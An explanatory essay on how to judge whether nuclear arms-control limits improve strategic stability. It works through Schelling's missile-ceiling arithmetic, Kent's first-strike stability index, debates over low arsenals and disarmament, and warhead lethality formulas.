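# How to judge whether an arms-control limit improves military stability

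## What it means for a weapons limit to improve stability

Hedley Bull, an early theorist of arms control, called it "cooperation between antagonistic pairs of states in the military field" (quoted in a book from Lynne Rienner Publishers). Its familiar form is treaties that cap or ban weapons. The term also covers rules about where bombers may fly, exchanges of information, and tacit arms control, in which each side holds back only while the other does, without a signed agreement.

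In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (1960, reprinted in 2005), the economist Thomas Schelling proposed judging any weapons limit by whether its technological and economic consequences favour military stability. He thought the answer would rarely depend much on whether the limit meant more or fewer weapons, or bigger or smaller ones, and that for some limits those words would not apply at all. One of his examples is a ban on reconnaissance satellites. The number of satellites does not determine whether a ban would help. It would make both sides safer if the satellites mainly help an attacker find targets, but less safe if they mainly give a defender warning.

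Schelling wrote for *Arms Control*, a 1960 special issue of the journal *Daedalus*. In its foreword, the engineer Jerome Wiesner complained that even the classified literature contained little of substance on the subject. The reasoning behind Schelling's test was then only two or three years old.

### Two gunmen

Deterrence is the prevention of an attack by the threat of what would follow it. With nuclear weapons, the threat is retaliation. In *Surprise Attack and Disarmament* (1960), a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling argues that this threat depends on the weapons that would survive a first strike and that their owner could still fire back. A first strike is an attack meant to destroy the other side's nuclear forces before anyone can launch them. By the late 1950s the United States and the Soviet Union could each more or less obliterate the other, but that was not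 enough to deter an attack if a first strike could destroy the weapons needed for retaliation. Schelling reckoned that two hundred bombers safe from attack may be worth as much as two thousand with a one-in-ten chance of surviving.

His illustration is a pair of gunmen in the Old West. Either man could kill the other with his revolver, and in that sense they were in balance, but whoever drew first would probably live. Even a man with no wish to fight therefore had a reason to shoot, because the other might be about to kill him in self-defence. If each man, though hit, would live long enough to shoot back with a steady aim, that reason to draw first would disappear, even though both men would still have their guns and the guns would be as deadly as before.

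Stability is a state of forces in which neither side would gain enough from attacking first to be tempted, even in a crisis or after a false alarm. Schelling recalled in his foreword to *Strategic Stability* (Colby and Gerson, 2013) that the word came from elementary physics, where a stable equilibrium is one that recovers after a disturbance. Strategists have since distinguished crisis stability, the absence of pressure to strike first once war seems likely, from arms-race stability, the absence of pressure to build more or different weapons because the rival might.

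Measures against surprise attack have the uncomfortable feature of protecting weapons before they protect people. A city such as Chicago can't be buried or kept in the air, as weapons can, and an air defence with only an even chance of saving it would be unreliable. But a defence that saved a large part of the bomber force might be enough to make an attack not worthwhile. More uncomfortable still, in Schelling's account a weapon that can kill only civilians, and cannot hit the enemy's missiles, is "profoundly defensive", because its owner gains nothing by using it first. He compared this arrangement to an exchange of hostages, in which each side holds the other's population while leaving it at home.

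### The break with disarmament

Most earlier proposals were based on the assumption that fewer and weaker weapons made war less likely. The ultimate goal was to abolish weapons, or to leave them only with some world authority, and advocates usually justified limited measures as steps toward that goal. In *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, the political scientist Robert Jervis recalls that people in the 1950s thought of disarmament and military policy as separate subjects, if not opposites.

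Work on surprise attack changed this. In 1957 the Gaither Committee, a panel advising the US government, concluded that the American retaliatory force could not be counted on to survive an attack. The next year five Western and five Eastern countries sent delegations to a conference in Geneva on safeguards against surprise attack. The Western five met first in Washington, where an unpublished paper by the strategist Albert Wohlstetter, "The Delicate Balance of Terror", circulated among them. Schelling remembered it as the decisive document. He recalled that the participants came to see surprise attack as something that might work, as well as being treacherous, and that a government might launch one solely because it feared being attacked first.

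Safeguards against surprise attack are meant to keep nuclear weapons in working order, so they are an odd first step toward abolishing them. Schelling accepted this and argued that negotiators should treat it as an open question whether to seek more arms, fewer arms, different arms, or new arrangements for existing arms. He added that arms control might cost money and did not require trust, since both sides had a selfish interest in reducing the advantage of going first. He pointed out that ancient despots who hated each other had kept the peace by exchanging hostages and drinking from the same glass.

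He called stable deterrence "a poor second best" to a peaceful world without arms, but he doubted that total disarmament was easier to achieve than stable deterrence. Institutions that could abolish weapons and prevent every later arms race might also be able to keep weapons without using them, and he suspected that people who thought only the first was possible were applying a double standard. He also argued that countries in a nearly disarmed world would be nervous, because a small number of hidden weapons matters far more when nobody else has many.

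The historian Benjamin Wilson is unimpressed by that last argument. In the Harvard Gazette interview *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren’t peacemakers we thought they were* (2025), he notes that Cold War strategists worked hard to dismiss disarmament as utopian and destabilizing, a conclusion that was very convenient for the military research organisations they represented. That is a good reason to look hard at the argument, but it does not refute it, since hidden weapons do matter more when there are few others. Still, the argument shows less than its users wanted, because it covers only the reward for cheating, and not whether cheating would be likely or how bad a war would be if it began with almost no weapons.

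### Inventions that both sides might wish away

Schelling's way of deciding which weapons to limit was to ask which technical achievements, available to both sides, one should wish had never happened, and which failures one should wish had been successes. The answers rarely depend on how horrible a weapon is. Accurate long-range missiles are an invention to regret because they allow an attacker to destroy missiles on the ground. Nuclear-powered aircraft, which never became practical, may be a failure to regret because they might have kept retaliatory bombers cheaply in the air and out of reach. One should hope that nobody finds an economical way to neutralise missile submarines. Warning systems cause trouble when they are good enough to act on but bad enough to be wrong. Schelling left open whether to wish that they were so nearly perfect that false alarms could hardly happen, or so poor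 that no one would ever be tempted to rely on them.

This thought experiment has practical use because an agreement can sometimes bring about what both sides wish for. If both wish that radar could see beyond the curve of the Earth, each can let the other build observation posts on its territory. It also helps that the thought experiment gives every invention to both sides at once. A general offered more accurate missiles will accept them, but if the other side gets them too, the general has to consider the danger to the silos at home.

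The idea that a weapons limit can improve stability assumes that military technology is itself one of the main things that determine how likely war is, a premise Schelling stated openly. The historian Francis Gavin is the latest to question the reading of history behind such claims, in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* (2026).

### Questions to ask of a limit

Schelling left no checklist, but his two pieces from 1960 supply the questions that one would put to any proposed limit:

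1. Does it reduce what either side would gain by striking first?
2. Does it help retaliatory forces to survive an attack?
3. Does it allow leaders time to wait out a false alarm?
4. Does it make cheating less rewarding?
5. Does it calm the arms race, or feed it?

The gain from striking first is closely tied to the survival of retaliatory forces, since an attacker gains mostly by destroying weapons that would otherwise be used against him. But a weapon that is safe from attack can still threaten the enemy's forces. A missile well protected in its silo, for example, may be a counterforce weapon, meaning one aimed at the enemy's weapons rather than its cities. Schelling described two extremes. A pure strike-back weapon is inaccurate, well hidden and extremely destructive, and its owner loses nothing by waiting. A pure strike-first weapon is either so exposed that it would not survive an attack,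 or so specialised in hitting unlaunched missiles and bombers that it would be nearly useless afterwards. An exposed weapon gives the enemy a target and gives its owner a motive to fire before losing it. Most real weapons lie between the extremes, so nobody can simply sort an arsenal into good and bad. By the mid-1980s Schelling had summarised the ideal as retaliatory weapons "neither susceptible to preemption nor capable of preemption", a phrase Michael Krepon quotes in Arms Control Wonk's *What Went Wrong with Arms Control?* (2013). Preemption means striking first in the belief that the enemy is about to.

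A measure can help retaliatory forces survive and at the same time reduce the time available to discover that an alarm is false, for instance because radar has picked up a meteor. *Keynes Goes Nuclear* (Wilson, 2019) describes how Wohlstetter, worried in 1956 that Soviet bombs would hit American bombers on their runways, recommended getting them airborne within minutes of an alarm. By October 1957 the force's commander was placing up to a third of the bombers on fifteen-minute alert. This made them more likely to survive an attack, but also more likely to take off by mistake. Wohlstetter therefore proposed that bombers sent up on a warning fly only to a set point and continue only if they received a further order. That procedure guards against bombers attacking because of a false alarm, but Moscow could still mistake their flight for an attack. In April 1958 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei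 Gromyko, said that if Soviet bombers also took off on a false alarm, the two air fleets might sight each other over the Arctic and each conclude that the attack was real.

High alert also can't be sustained for long. Fuel runs low and pilots tire, so a government that has put all its aircraft in the air must soon either use them or land them, perhaps while an enemy watches and waits for them to come down. Schelling wanted forces "peculiarly good at waiting out crises", and meant this as a design requirement, like range or payload.

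The question about cheating is what a violator would gain, which is separate from whether inspectors would notice. Breakout, a rapid buildup past an agreed limit that is completed before the other side can respond, is worth attempting only if the extra weapons would make a first strike succeed. The larger the forces a first strike must overcome, the more weapons a cheater has to hide, so an equal ceiling on missiles can be safer when it is higher. Schelling also cited the American reaction to Sputnik, the first Soviet satellite, in 1957. He thought Americans took it calmly because they felt so well armed that no single achievement could upset the balance. The example is debatable, since many Americans were alarmed.

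The arms race depends largely on what each side knows about the other's forces. Suppose that each feels secure so long as the other has fewer than twice as many missiles. If both can count the other's missiles, they can stop at a modest number. If neither can, each has to build against the worst it can imagine, and the other then has to respond to that buildup. Schelling admitted that no real calculation is so simple. He also saw that the evidence needed to reassure a rival about missile numbers may also help that rival target the missiles.

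Schelling called it discouraging that answering these questions takes detailed analysis, on which experts will disagree, and that the answers go out of date quickly. Negotiators might ban a precise guidance system because it favours the attacker, and find out later that mobile missiles, which are stabilizing because they are hard to hit, could not work without it. Careful analysis also tends to recommend finely drawn limits, which are hard to agree on and may be impossible to keep. The narrower a measure is, the more plainly it favours one side, whereas the biases in a large package may cancel out. Tacit arms control, which has no formal agreement behind it, needs simple limits. When Schelling wrote, neither superpower had openly tested a nuclear weapon for some time, although they had no formal agreement to stop. He thought this halt much more durable than a selective one would be, because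 each side could recognise "no tests" as the limit without discussing it.

### Three aims that can conflict

Arms control has always had purposes besides stability. In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin gave it three aims: to avoid a war that neither side wants, to reduce the costs and risks of competing in arms, and to limit the violence of a war if one comes. The Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, calls these the canonical objectives of Cold War arms control. Krepon adds in Arms Control Wonk's *Heroes of Arms Control* (2019) that the two men set no final goal beyond these aims, such as zero weapons.

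A limit may serve one aim of arms control while working against another. Making war less likely can be expensive. Schelling imagined an American programme that would sharply raise the defence budget for better-protected missiles and better communications, so that the force would not have to react quickly. Making war less violent can also weaken deterrence. A ban on "dirty" bombs, which spread a great deal of radioactive fallout, would spare many lives in a war. But fallout works slowly, so it is of little use to an attacker trying to prevent retaliation, and it adds to the punishment that a retaliating victim can inflict. Schelling called it a genuine strategic question whether one should want such a ban, and the strategist Bernard Brodie went further, suggesting that deterrence might need "super-dirty bombs". The choice of targets involves the same conflict. A war fought against missile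 silos might kill fewer people than one fought against cities, but the weapons suited to it are the ones that make striking first more advantageous.

Schelling fairly clearly ranked the likelihood of war first. He gave it most of his attention and was "not much impressed" by the cost of the arms race. That ranking is defensible when the war would be an exchange of hydrogen bombs, but it is still a value judgement. Someone who thought deterrence was bound to fail eventually would have good reason to put limiting the war's violence first.

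Governments want more from their weapons than stability. During the Cold War the United States was committed to defending Western Europe, if necessary with nuclear weapons. A perfectly stable balance seemed to undermine that promise, because Moscow would have little reason to believe that Washington might strike first if neither superpower could gain by it. Some strategists concluded that the United States could not accept so much stability. Jervis replies that this treats a small war and a nuclear one as separate, when any fighting might get out of control and the fear that it would is itself a deterrent. In *What History Can Teach*, the historian James Cameron (2020) argues that American leaders of the 1960s and 1970s also used arms control for wider purposes, including keeping West Germany from acquiring nuclear weapons. If so, an agreement may do little for the balance of forces and still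 be worth having, for reasons that the five questions, which test only stability, do not cover.

### A word without an agreed meaning

Michael Gerson writes in the *Strategic Stability* collection that "strategic stability" has never had one accepted definition or an agreed measure. In a chapter of the same book, the physicist James Acton reports three senses in common use. In the narrowest, it means that no state has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first or to build up its nuclear forces. In a broader sense, it means that nuclear-armed states are not fighting each other, and in the broadest, that a region or the whole world is at peace. Acton writes that the Russian government uses the phrase like "diplomatic spackling paste". He also counted 49 uses of "stable" and related words in the main text of the US government's 2010 review of nuclear policy, which defines none of them.

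Wilson makes a more serious charge than vagueness. He argues that Schelling took the idea of stability from economics rather than from the logic of nuclear weapons. Schelling had trained in the 1940s as a builder of Keynesian models of the national economy, and in 1958 he used the same mathematics to describe deterrence as a system that may or may not settle down after a shock. By Wilson's account, other strategists then applied the word "stability" to plans for basing and protecting weapons that they had worked out years earlier. The idea's origin proves little, since a borrowed model can be a good one. But applying the word to decisions already made is a real problem for anyone who hopes to use stability as a test, because a test that its users can always pass cannot show whether a decision was sound.

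Acton defines stability narrowly enough that claims about it can be false. A crisis is stable if neither side has or perceives a reason to use nuclear weapons first *out of fear that the other is about to*. Arms-race stability means that no state enlarges or improves its nuclear force out of fear that an opponent would gain by going first in a future crisis. One of his examples is Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, who learned early in 1962 that the United States had studied a plan for a first strike during the previous summer's crisis over Berlin. The news appears to have been part of the reason he sent missiles to Cuba. Acton says perception counts as much as hardware. Strong silos and hidden submarines are necessary for crisis stability, but they do not guarantee it, since bad advice or a misread signal can also frighten a government into striking first.

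Acton's narrow definition also makes disagreements easier to see. Some American strategists want the ability to destroy a small adversary's nuclear weapons, so that a leader facing defeat could not use them as a last resort. They admit that this might make the adversary quicker to launch, but they think the benefit justifies the risk. Under a broad definition, both they and their opponents would be arguing for stability. Acton's definition makes it clear that these strategists would accept less stability in order to prevent last-resort nuclear use, so others can debate whether that trade is worthwhile.

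The definition leaves out a lot. For example, a state that is losing a conventional war may explode a nuclear weapon to make its enemy stop, even if it does not fear that the enemy is about to use one. Acton does not count this as instability, for the practical reason that it needs a different remedy. Better-protected missiles would not remove such a state's reason to use a nuclear weapon, but a smaller gap in conventional strength might.

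## An equal ceiling on missiles, and why a higher one can be safer

In *Surprise Attack and Disarmament*, Schelling used a short calculation to show how a higher ceiling can be safer. Two countries agree to have equal numbers of missiles. Each believes it must have about 100 left after a surprise attack, because retaliation with fewer would not be terrible enough to deter the attack. Schelling set the kill probability, the chance that one warhead fired at one protected target destroys it, at one half.

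If each country has 200 missiles, an attacker has to destroy just over 100 of the other side's, so he fires one missile at each and about half succeed. If each has 400, he has to destroy 300. One missile per target would leave 200 intact, and since he cannot tell which ones survived, he has to fire a second at every target, for a total of 800. If each has 800, he has to destroy 700, which takes three missiles per target, or 2,400 in total.

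Each round of firing multiplies the number of intact targets by the chance that a shot fails. With N targets, a kill probability of p and k shots at each target, the attack uses kN missiles and leaves, on average,

survivors = N(1 − p)^k

| Missiles allowed to each side | Shots needed per target | Missiles the attacker needs | Missiles he must have beyond the ceiling | Survivors if he has kept to the ceiling |
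|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 0 | 100 |
| 400 | 2 | 800 | 400 | 200 |
| 800 | 3 | 2,400 | 1,600 | 400 |

Schelling concluded that with a higher ceiling, more missiles survive an attack by a country that has kept to the agreement, and cheating has to be on a much larger scale before it is worthwhile. At a ceiling of 200, a few hidden missiles would bring the survivors below 100. At 800, the cheater would have to hide 1,600 to do the same, twice as many as the agreement allows it. Schelling added that if the permitted numbers already strained both budgets, the expense alone might keep either side from building that many more.

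### What the result depends on

The kill probability matters a great deal. If it is 0.9, one shot per target is enough, and the attacker needs (N − 100)/0.9 missiles: 111 against a force of 200, 333 against 400, and 778 against 800. The ceiling allows him that many in each case. The attack uses his full allowance only when N reaches 1,000, so at any lower ceiling either country could disarm the other without exceeding the limit.

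More generally, an attacker who fires one missile at each of the other side's N missiles, with kill probability p, leaves N(1 − p) of them. To guarantee 100 survivors, the ceiling must therefore be at least 100/(1 − p), which is 200 for a kill probability of one half, 1,000 for 0.9 and 10,000 for 0.99. A higher ceiling is still better in the 0.9 case, since an attacker who has reduced the other side to 100 missiles has about 89 left at a ceiling of 200 and only about 22 at 800. But neither ceiling guarantees 100 survivors. Putting several warheads on each missile makes matters worse, because a limit on missiles then no longer limits the number of shots.

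The figure of 100 survivors is arbitrary too. If 20 would deter an attack, a ceiling of 200 would be high enough even at a kill probability of 0.9.

Schelling also assumes, in a footnote, that the attacker fires all his missiles together, or in rounds without learning which targets he has already hit. In the third round against 800 missiles, he therefore wastes three-quarters of his shots on targets he has already destroyed. An attacker who could check the result of each shot and fire only at the surviving missiles would need an average of two missiles per kill. He would need 600 missiles instead of 800 against a force of 400, and 1,400 instead of 2,400 against a force of 800. However high the ceiling, he would never need more than twice the permitted number. But checking takes time, which the victim could use to launch.

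Schelling wrote that an attacker might need a superiority of ten to one when missile numbers are high, but only two or three to one when they are low. His worked example doesn't support such a steep rise. With its kill probability of 0.5, the ratio reaches ten to one only when each side has about 100,000 missiles. His claim fits a much less effective missile, with a kill probability of 0.2. The attacker then needs about three to one against 200 missiles and ten to one against about 930.

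He called the exercise "much too specialized to be a strong argument for arms races" and concluded from it only that disarmament does not always lead to stability.

The calculation is hardest to escape at very low numbers. The journalist Richard Rovere had argued that ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers would make aggression a folly even for an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, replied that even if the ten bombers stood at ten separate places, in extremely strong shelters, each would have about one chance in a million of surviving. If the enemy aims a thousand missiles at each shelter, the formula gives that result even when each missile has only a 1.4 per cent chance of destroying its target. Such a large imbalance might arise under a very low ceiling if one country broke out of it and the other did not notice in time.

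### Comparing the cost of striking first and second

A government cannot work out from the number of surviving missiles alone how much damage they would do to its cities, or whether it would be better off attacking than waiting. In October 1958, as American officials prepared for the Geneva conference on surprise attack, the top-secret working paper *Stability* (McRae, Lowry and Harrison, 1958) proposed a fuller test, which compared the damage to both countries' cities if the Soviet Union struck first with the damage if the United States did.

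They called damage "critical" if it killed 20 per cent of a country's urban population and "lethal" if it killed 50 per cent, and admitted that these thresholds were arbitrary. In their main calculation, the attacker fires at missile bases until it has cut the coming retaliation to the critical level, then fires any remaining missiles at cities. The victim fires all its remaining missiles at the attacker's cities. The paper scores stability on a scale from −5 to +6. At the least stable extreme, either country could annihilate the other by attacking first and escape serious harm. At the most stable, an attack by either would be a disaster for both.

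McRae and his colleagues gave each side 100, 200, 400 or 800 missiles and varied the weapons' accuracy and explosive power and the strength of the bases. The number of missiles mattered much less than the other three factors. Larger forces tended to make stable situations more stable and unstable ones more unstable, with a very slight trend toward stability overall. For example, with two-megaton warheads, a typical miss of one mile and well-protected bases, the stability score rose from −1 at 100 missiles a side to +5 at 200 and +6 at 400. With ten-megaton warheads and a typical miss of half a mile, the score stayed negative at all four force sizes, even for the strongest bases.

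This only partly supports Schelling. Large forces could make things worse partly because the paper assumes three missiles at each base, so one accurate shot could destroy three. An attacker with an equal force then has missiles left over to use against cities, and this surplus grows with the ceiling. With half-mile accuracy and 400 or 800 missiles a side, about half the attacker's missiles remained unused in the unstable cases. Limiting each base to one missile might have done more good than changing the ceiling.

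The paper also gives a reason to doubt that equal numbers of missiles mean equal deterrence. American cities were larger in area and less densely populated than Soviet ones, so the same missiles would do different amounts of damage in the two countries. The number of surviving missiles each side needed for deterrence, which Schelling set at 100, would therefore differ.

Thirty years later the retired Air Force general Glenn Kent and two assistants reduced the comparison to a single index. He describes it in *Thinking About America's Defense*, a memoir that the research organisation RAND published in 2008. Kent disliked the usual account of deterrence, which compared what the Soviet Union would suffer if it attacked with what it would suffer if nothing happened. In a crisis, he thought, leaders would also compare attacking with being attacked. He gave each country a cost for a nuclear war:

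C = D(own) + λ(1 − D(enemy))

Here D(own) is the fraction of the country's people, industry and other valued assets that the war destroys, and D(enemy) is the same fraction for its opponent. The second term counts damage that the country failed to inflict. Kent set its weight, λ, at 0.3, since he assumed that leaders care more about protecting their own country than about hurting the other. He then calculated the cost to each country of striking first, C₁, and of striking second, C₂, and multiplied the two ratios:

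index = (C₁/C₂ for the United States) × (C₁/C₂ for the Soviet Union)

An index of one means neither side gains by striking first, and an index of zero means at least one side could strike first and lose nothing.

Suppose two countries are identical, and whichever strikes first suffers 40 per cent damage and inflicts 80 per cent. The attacker's cost is 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.20, or 0.46, and the victim's is 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.60, or 0.98. The ratio of the two costs is 0.47, and the index is 0.22. If better-protected missiles allow the victim to inflict 75 per cent damage in return, the costs become 0.81 and 0.88, and the index rises to 0.86.

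Kent calculated the expected cost of waiting by multiplying the cost of striking second, C₂, by the chance that the enemy attacks. If peace costs nothing, a government that considers only these costs would strike first when it believes that chance is greater than C₁/C₂, where C₁ is the cost of striking first. That threshold is 47 per cent in the weaker of the two cases and about 93 per cent in the stronger.

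Kent called this quantity first-strike stability. It covers only the part of crisis stability that comes from the forces themselves, and leaves out panic, bad information and misjudged intentions, which he did not believe anyone could quantify. *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) applied the method to the superpowers and found no undue instability, and *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses* (Kent and Thaler, 1990) still found the balance robust. The 1988 study also concluded that merely cutting the totals would do little for stability and might reduce it, because the kinds of weapons and how they were based mattered more. Kent's RAND memoir gives the example of a treaty that reduced the number of missile submarines without raising the share at sea. Kent and his colleagues also found that some cheating could be stabilizing, an awkward result that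 they chose not to emphasise. If each country knows that the other has extra missiles but not where they are, those missiles are bound to survive.

Large forces do well on such an index partly because each additional nuclear weapon adds less damage. Canavan (2001), in *Analysis of Decisions in Multilateral Engagements*, a Los Alamos National Laboratory paper, uses a simple curve for a country with about a thousand important targets. On that curve, a first strike that cuts the retaliation from 4,000 weapons to 2,000 reduces the damage from 98 per cent to 86 per cent, so the attacker gains little. Cutting it from 400 to 200 reduces the damage from 33 per cent to 18 per cent. The war with smaller forces is far less destructive either way, but striking first makes a bigger relative difference to the damage, and the index depends on ratios.

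Canavan objects to the ratio as a guide to decisions. Nobody plans to strike second, he argues, so a government would compare what it would lose by striking first with what it would lose by leaving its aims unfulfilled. In his own calculations, too, smaller forces are not necessarily more stable, but the results depend heavily on what leaders want. When he halved the weight that both sides gave to hurting the other, which satellites cannot observe, the incentives to strike disappeared across the whole range of arms reductions he studied. Davis (1989) warns in *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking* that a first strike might come from desperation and fatalism more than from calculation. These measures are therefore better for comparing two possible ceilings than for judging how close a war is, and Kent normally used his index to make such comparisons.

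### Accidents and accidental wars

People who favour low ceilings often begin by arguing that more weapons create more chances for something to go wrong, such as a bomb falling from an aircraft or an officer acting without orders. Neither the missile arithmetic nor Kent's index includes this danger.

Schelling (1960), in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, accepted that accidents would happen but denied that they cause wars. A war needs a decision, and an accident is most likely to produce one when a government is afraid to wait. Schelling therefore wanted to deter governments from starting a war out of fear as well as by calculation. To deter both, starting a war has to look worse than peace, and also look like a bad precaution against an attack the other side may be about to launch.

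He therefore distinguished forces prone to accidents from forces prone to accidental war. He supposed, for the sake of argument, that bombers kept constantly in the air have more accidents than bombers on the ground. They may still make accidental war less likely, because a government with some bombers safely aloft need not react at once to an ambiguous warning, and its rival, knowing this, has less reason to fear a hasty attack. A low ceiling that left both sides with forces too small to survive an attack might reduce the number of accidents but make each one more dangerous.

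Schelling also pointed out that, for a given number of weapons, a larger budget can buy more reliable communications and stricter command procedures. But this also supports low numbers, since a government with a fixed budget can spend more on the safety of each weapon if it has fewer of them. And a nuclear explosion in the wrong place would be a catastrophe even if no war followed. Schelling's argument is much stronger against cuts that leave forces exposed than against cuts that leave a smaller arsenal just as secure.

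Keeping forces on high alert, as the United States did with bombers in 1957, protects them but makes mistakes more likely. Putting more submarines to sea and more bombers on alert raises Kent's index, and in his RAND memoir he recommends that leaders regard such moves early in a crisis as stabilizing, though he would prefer forces that are always secure. Schelling agreed that an extraordinary alert may deter an attack while it lasts, but warned that it makes each side more likely to misread a false alarm or an accident. Because the side that stands down first is exposed, he wanted the two governments to have the means to negotiate a simultaneous stand-down quickly, and to have thought about its timetable beforehand. Kent's formula includes none of these considerations, so a higher index is not enough to show that an alert is wise.

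### Small arsenals

The other argument for low numbers is that deterrence may fail. In Schelling's example, raising the ceiling from 200 to 400 increases the number of missiles that survive an attack by an equal force from 100 to 200. The surviving missiles deter the attack, but if it happened anyway, they would land on the attacker's cities. If twice as many missiles did twice the damage, the higher ceiling would lower the expected damage from retaliation only if it more than halved the chance of war. Nobody has a reliable way to show that it would. Someone who puts limiting the war's violence first can therefore accept Schelling's arithmetic and still prefer the lower ceiling.

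A low ceiling can be stable if the weapons are hard to find. When an attacker cannot locate a missile, its kill probability is close to zero, so the formula gives about N survivors however many shots he has. A country that needs 100 missiles for retaliation could be as safe with 100 hidden ones as with 800 in silos. The Cato Institute (2013), a libertarian research organisation in Washington, argued that the United States did not need nearly 1,600 deployed weapons spread across bombers, land-based missiles and submarines. It argued that a smaller arsenal kept entirely on submarines would still deter attacks on the country and its allies, and estimated that the change would save about 20 billion dollars a year.

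Such a force would have to avoid the trap Kent identified. A submarine in port is an easy target, and it may carry a large share of a small arsenal. The force's survival therefore depends on how many warheads are at sea on an ordinary day, and a treaty that counts only the total does not control that number.

A third nuclear power makes it harder to choose a low ceiling. When Canavan added a weak country to his calculations, a strong country could mount a large attack on it with a small part of its forces, and the weak country could retaliate only weakly. The strong country's incentive to strike grew when the weak country's arsenal was very small, and the weak country had its own incentive to strike before it lost its weapons. This suggests that a ceiling low enough to suit two equal rivals may no longer suit them once they have to consider a third country, though it doesn't show that every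 country needs a large arsenal.

### From a few weapons to none

In January 2007, Henry Kissinger, William Perry, Sam Nunn and George Shultz called in *The Wall Street Journal* for a world without nuclear weapons. Their article revived an old debate, which led to the research project behind *Stability at Low Numbers* (2019). President Obama adopted the goal in a speech in Prague in April 2009. Later that year, Schelling complained in *A world without nuclear weapons?* (2009) that hardly anyone had explained why such a world should be safer than one with some nuclear weapons.

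His main point was that governments can dismantle weapons but cannot get rid of the ability to make them. He wrote that Switzerland does not really have an army, but could have one tomorrow if it decided today. For nuclear weapons, what matters is how many a government could produce, and how soon. The United States had taken about five years to build its first two. India, which had already made some, might need a few weeks or less. Inspectors could not rule out secret stocks, since enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in the freezer compartment of his refrigerator. He thought that a responsible government would make sure it had such material available in a crisis, and would have to assume that others were doing the same.

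If a major war then began, or seemed likely, each former nuclear power would race to rearm. The first to finish a few bombs might use them on its rivals' laboratories and stocks. It might instead threaten to do so unless they admitted its inspectors, or attack their leaders and demand surrender. Schelling noted that any of these would count as self-defence. Less violently, all sides might hurriedly agree to rearm to a modest level under the existing inspection system. On the whole he expected a "nervous world" of prepared target lists, practice drills and a constant urge to strike first.

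The scenario is plausible, but it is less clear that it is worse than the present situation. A race that takes weeks leaves far more time for diplomacy than a missile attack. A country with three or four new bombs also might not be able to stop the others from building their own. As with missiles, a few bombs will not destroy the workshops if there are many and the attacker doesn't know where they are. Schelling expected intelligence agencies to concentrate on finding these sites. They might succeed, depending on how many sites there were and how well each government had hidden them. His argument also rests on a comparison with what he called the "nuclear quiet" of 2009, when he saw no sign of an arms race among the existing nuclear powers. If that quiet did not last, the case for keeping some weapons would be weaker.

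He argued more convincingly against the hope that a world without nuclear weapons would also be free of major wars. No country had nuclear weapons in 1939, but governments invented, built and used them before the war ended. It is hard to believe that a government losing a war on that scale would not use what is now known to build them again.

Schelling thought drastic reductions in the American and Russian arsenals made sense and hoped they would happen, though he named no number at which to stop. He was more worried by proposals to lower the readiness of the remaining weapons, for instance by storing warheads away from their missiles. An attacker could then disable a weapon by destroying the missile, the warhead or the means of bringing them together. Central storage would also undo the protection of spreading weapons out, because a hundred warheads in one depot make a single target even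 if their missiles are scattered across a continent.

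## Test bans, bomb size and accuracy

Schelling's missile arithmetic took the kill probability as given. For a missile in a silo, that probability depends on the attacking warhead's yield, how close it lands and how much blast the silo can withstand. Test bans and ceilings on bomb size constrain yield, so their effect on stability depends largely on how much yield matters compared with accuracy and silo strength.

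The standard measure of a warhead's power to destroy a protected target is its lethality:

K = Y^(2/3) / CEP²

Y is the yield in megatons (millions of tons of TNT). CEP, the "circular error probable", is the aiming error in nautical miles. Half the warheads fired at a point land within that distance of it. The physicist David Hafemeister derives the formula in *Science and society test VIII*, a set of worked problems from the early 1980s. He defines lethality as the area within which a warhead can destroy a given silo, divided by the area over which the warheads scatter. Near a nuclear explosion, blast pressure is proportional to the yield divided by the cube of the distance. The greatest distance at which a warhead can destroy the silo therefore grows with the cube root of its yield, and the area within that distance grows with Y^(2/3). The area of scatter grows with CEP².

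Halving a bomb's aiming error quadruples its lethality, the same effect as increasing its yield eightfold. A bomb with a quarter of the yield and half the aiming error is about 1.6 times as lethal as the original (0.40 × 4).

Hafemeister then converts lethality into a kill probability:

p = 1 − exp(−K / (0.22 × H^(2/3)))

H is the blast pressure, in pounds per square inch, that the silo can withstand. His example is a 0.75-megaton warhead from a Soviet SS-18 missile, with an aiming error of 0.15 nautical miles (about 280 metres), fired at an American Minuteman silo that can withstand 2,000 pounds per square inch. The warhead has a lethality of 36.7 and, if the missile works, a kill probability of 65 per cent. A warhead with a quarter of the yield and half the error would have a kill probability of 81 per cent. By the survivor formula, the ceiling that guarantees 100 survivors against one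 shot at each missile would rise from about 290 to about 530, even though every warhead had a smaller yield.

Accuracy also matters more than yield when the improvements are small. In this example, a 10 per cent increase in yield raises the kill probability by less than 4 per cent, while a 10 per cent cut in the aiming error raises it by about 11 per cent.

Scientific American (1983) reported that a half-megaton warhead would have to explode within about 300 metres of a Minuteman silo to destroy the missile inside, but that such precision is not particularly important in an attack on a city. A ceiling on yield could therefore weaken retaliation against cities more than a first strike on silos, because an attacker aiming at silos can make up for a smaller bomb with better guidance.

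### Three-quarters fewer megatons

In *Twelve Nonissues and Twelve Almost Nonissues* (1984), the strategist Herman Kahn wrote that the total explosive power of the American nuclear stockpile fell by 75 per cent between 1960 and 1983. He thought arms control contributed less to this than better accuracy did, because accuracy left the armed forces with less use for multi-megaton warheads.

Hafemeister's figures suggest that a typical American warhead became some 19 times as lethal to a silo between 1954 and 1970, even though its yield fell about 100-fold. Over the same period, the missiles' aiming error shrank about 20-fold, from five miles to a quarter of a mile, which alone would have multiplied lethality by 400. The smaller yield divided that gain by about 22.

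Wohlstetter, in *Rivals, But No "Race"* (1974), used the fall in explosive power as evidence against a spiralling arms race. He reported that between about 1960 and 1972 the number of American offensive warheads grew by half, while their average yield fell to less than a quarter of its earlier level. He also reported that their equivalent megatonnage nearly halved. This measure adds up each warhead's yield raised to the power of 2/3, so it tracks the area in which the warheads could wreck buildings. The decline is good evidence that the arsenal had become less destructive overall, but the measure leaves out accuracy, so it cannot show whether silos had become safer.

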